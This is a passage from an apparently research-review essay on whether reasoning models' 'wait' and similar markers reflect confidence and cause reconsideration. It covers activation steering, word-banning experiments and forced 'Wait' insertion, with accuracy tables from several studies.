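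Part of the confident sentence's effect came simply from repeating the answer. When the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" was used instead, the share of traces that stopped rose by 6.2, 18.2 and 23.8 points, more than half of the effect in two of the models.

Steering Qwen's activations was more effective than editing its text at making it reopen a final proposal. Strong steering towards low confidence reduced the share of traces that stopped within 256 tokens by 27.8 percentage points. Rewording the proposal as a guess reduced it by 15.8 points, and adding an uncertain sentence reduced it by only 4.6. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the activations is more reliable than changing the text. Their conclusion holds for preventing or triggering backtracking words, but not for getting the model to finish.

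### How strong the causal link is

These experiments are the best evidence so far that confidence affects whether a model reconsiders. They change something measured as confidence, without mentioning "wait", and the model's later behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is harder to explain on the learned-style reading, at least if markers are taken to have nothing to do with confidence. But the experiments cover only reconsiderations that follow a proposed answer, and many happen mid-calculation.

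Without steering, the link between stated confidence and stopping is weaker. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether a proposal was the last in its trace, and 0.22 when Cheng and colleagues compared proposals within the same trace. The highest possible value was a little under 0.6, because stopping is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals aren't final. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01 instead of 0.15.

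The confidence direction predicted stopping better than the ratings did in two models. The researchers measured how far the activations at each proposal already pointed along this direction, and this correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen. The correlation was zero in the distilled model, which learned from R1's traces. Yet the direction had its largest effect on backtracking words in that model, so a direction can strongly control a behaviour without predicting it in ordinary use.

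The result for the distilled model is puzzling because its activations along the direction did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46). Cheng and colleagues point out that the other two models went through reinforcement learning, and suggest testing whether that training strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. With only three models, the difference could have some other cause.

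The size of the added vector is another concern. In the single-token experiments, it was as long as an average activation at that layer, and the model's activations may never move that far along the direction without intervention. Stimulating a brain area similarly shows what the area can influence, but not how much it normally does. A better test would remove only the confidence direction and check whether reconsiderations stop depending on the quality of the answer. Researchers could also swap the direction's natural values between two proposals, much as Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions.

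It's also uncertain whether the direction represents the chance of being right. Given Kumaran's results, a direction fitted to stated confidence may partly represent the model's tendency to keep its answer. That would make its effect on stopping less surprising.

### Banning the words

The word "wait" could cause a model to reconsider, or it could just be a sign that the model is already reconsidering. If it causes reconsideration, a model that can't write it should reconsider less and make more mistakes on hard problems.

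Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words and their variants by making them almost impossible for the model to pick. The banned words included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also common words like "but", "now" and "any". The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems before and after the ban.

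| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% to −28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −13% to −16% |

Accuracy hardly fell, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so changes of two or three points mean little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result after making eight such words less likely. Accuracy on Math500 barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

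The models still checked their work under the ban. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and substituted its answer back into both equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

The ban lowered scores more in other models. Smaller Qwen3 models, which were trained on the traces of larger ones, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute these losses to how the models learned to reason, but the models' smaller size may also explain them. A model that reads images lost 7.25 points on one set of visual problems, while its responses became 60% shorter.

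Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a list of 35 markers in two small models fine-tuned on R1's traces. As a control, which such experiments need, they banned random words or words of similar frequency in separate runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, banning the markers raised accuracy on two broad sets of reasoning questions from 63.7% to 66.0% and from 38.7% to 41.5%, but lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 91.2% to 89.5%. Banning the control words gave worse results than banning the markers in every case, so the effect depends on which words are banned.

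The gains may come partly from the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, since shorter reasoning is more likely to fit. Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter distilled model used about 12,000 tokens per response on AIME problems, so the limit probably cut off many attempts at hard questions.

Yu and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each response still contained reflection. On arithmetic problems, banning the words from the larger model's responses almost never removed reflection. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. Asking the model to avoid the words and write formally removed reflection from many responses to the same problems, but made "wait" more common on another set of questions. Automated judges are unreliable, but these results agree with Wang and colleagues' examples, in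 which the word and the checking can each occur without the other.

### Adding the words

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *s1*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces, and whenever it was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added "Wait" it counted again and found three.

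This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off after about six additions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the particular word mattered, by blocking the end marker twice and adding different words or none.

| What they added | AIME 2024 | Math500 | GPQA-Diamond |
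|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the model could stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| No word, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" didn't help on any of the three test sets, and it lowered accuracy on two. Adding a word prevented most or all of that loss, so the benefit doesn't come from extra length alone. The experiment with prompted second attempts lacked this kind of control. But "Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, and the two tied on the other sets. The words probably work as a signal to check, and several of them work about equally well.

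Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often models changed their answers after "Wait" was added. A reasoning model fine-tuned on R1's traces kept the same AIME answer 98.9% of the time after the first "Wait" and 97.8% after the second, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. An ordinary 72-billion-parameter chat model changed 30% of its answers after the first "Wait", but its accuracy rose only from 15.6% to 16.7%. Some answers went back and forth. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered wrongly, corrected itself after one "Wait" and returned to the wrong answer after the next.

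More recent training doesn't seem to make adding "Wait" more useful. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), adding it made a small Qwen3.5 model reason for longer, but didn't restore the gains that longer reasoning normally brings. The model had gone through reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens.

Adding "Wait" at the end of a trace tests only one use of the word, because by then the model has usually settled on an answer. The added word resembles the late occurrences in *Oops, Wait*, which mostly introduce a double-check. "Wait" might have more effect earlier, while the model is still choosing between answers. Kou and colleagues came closer to testing this by inserting "Wait," partway through solutions, but their results were inconclusive.
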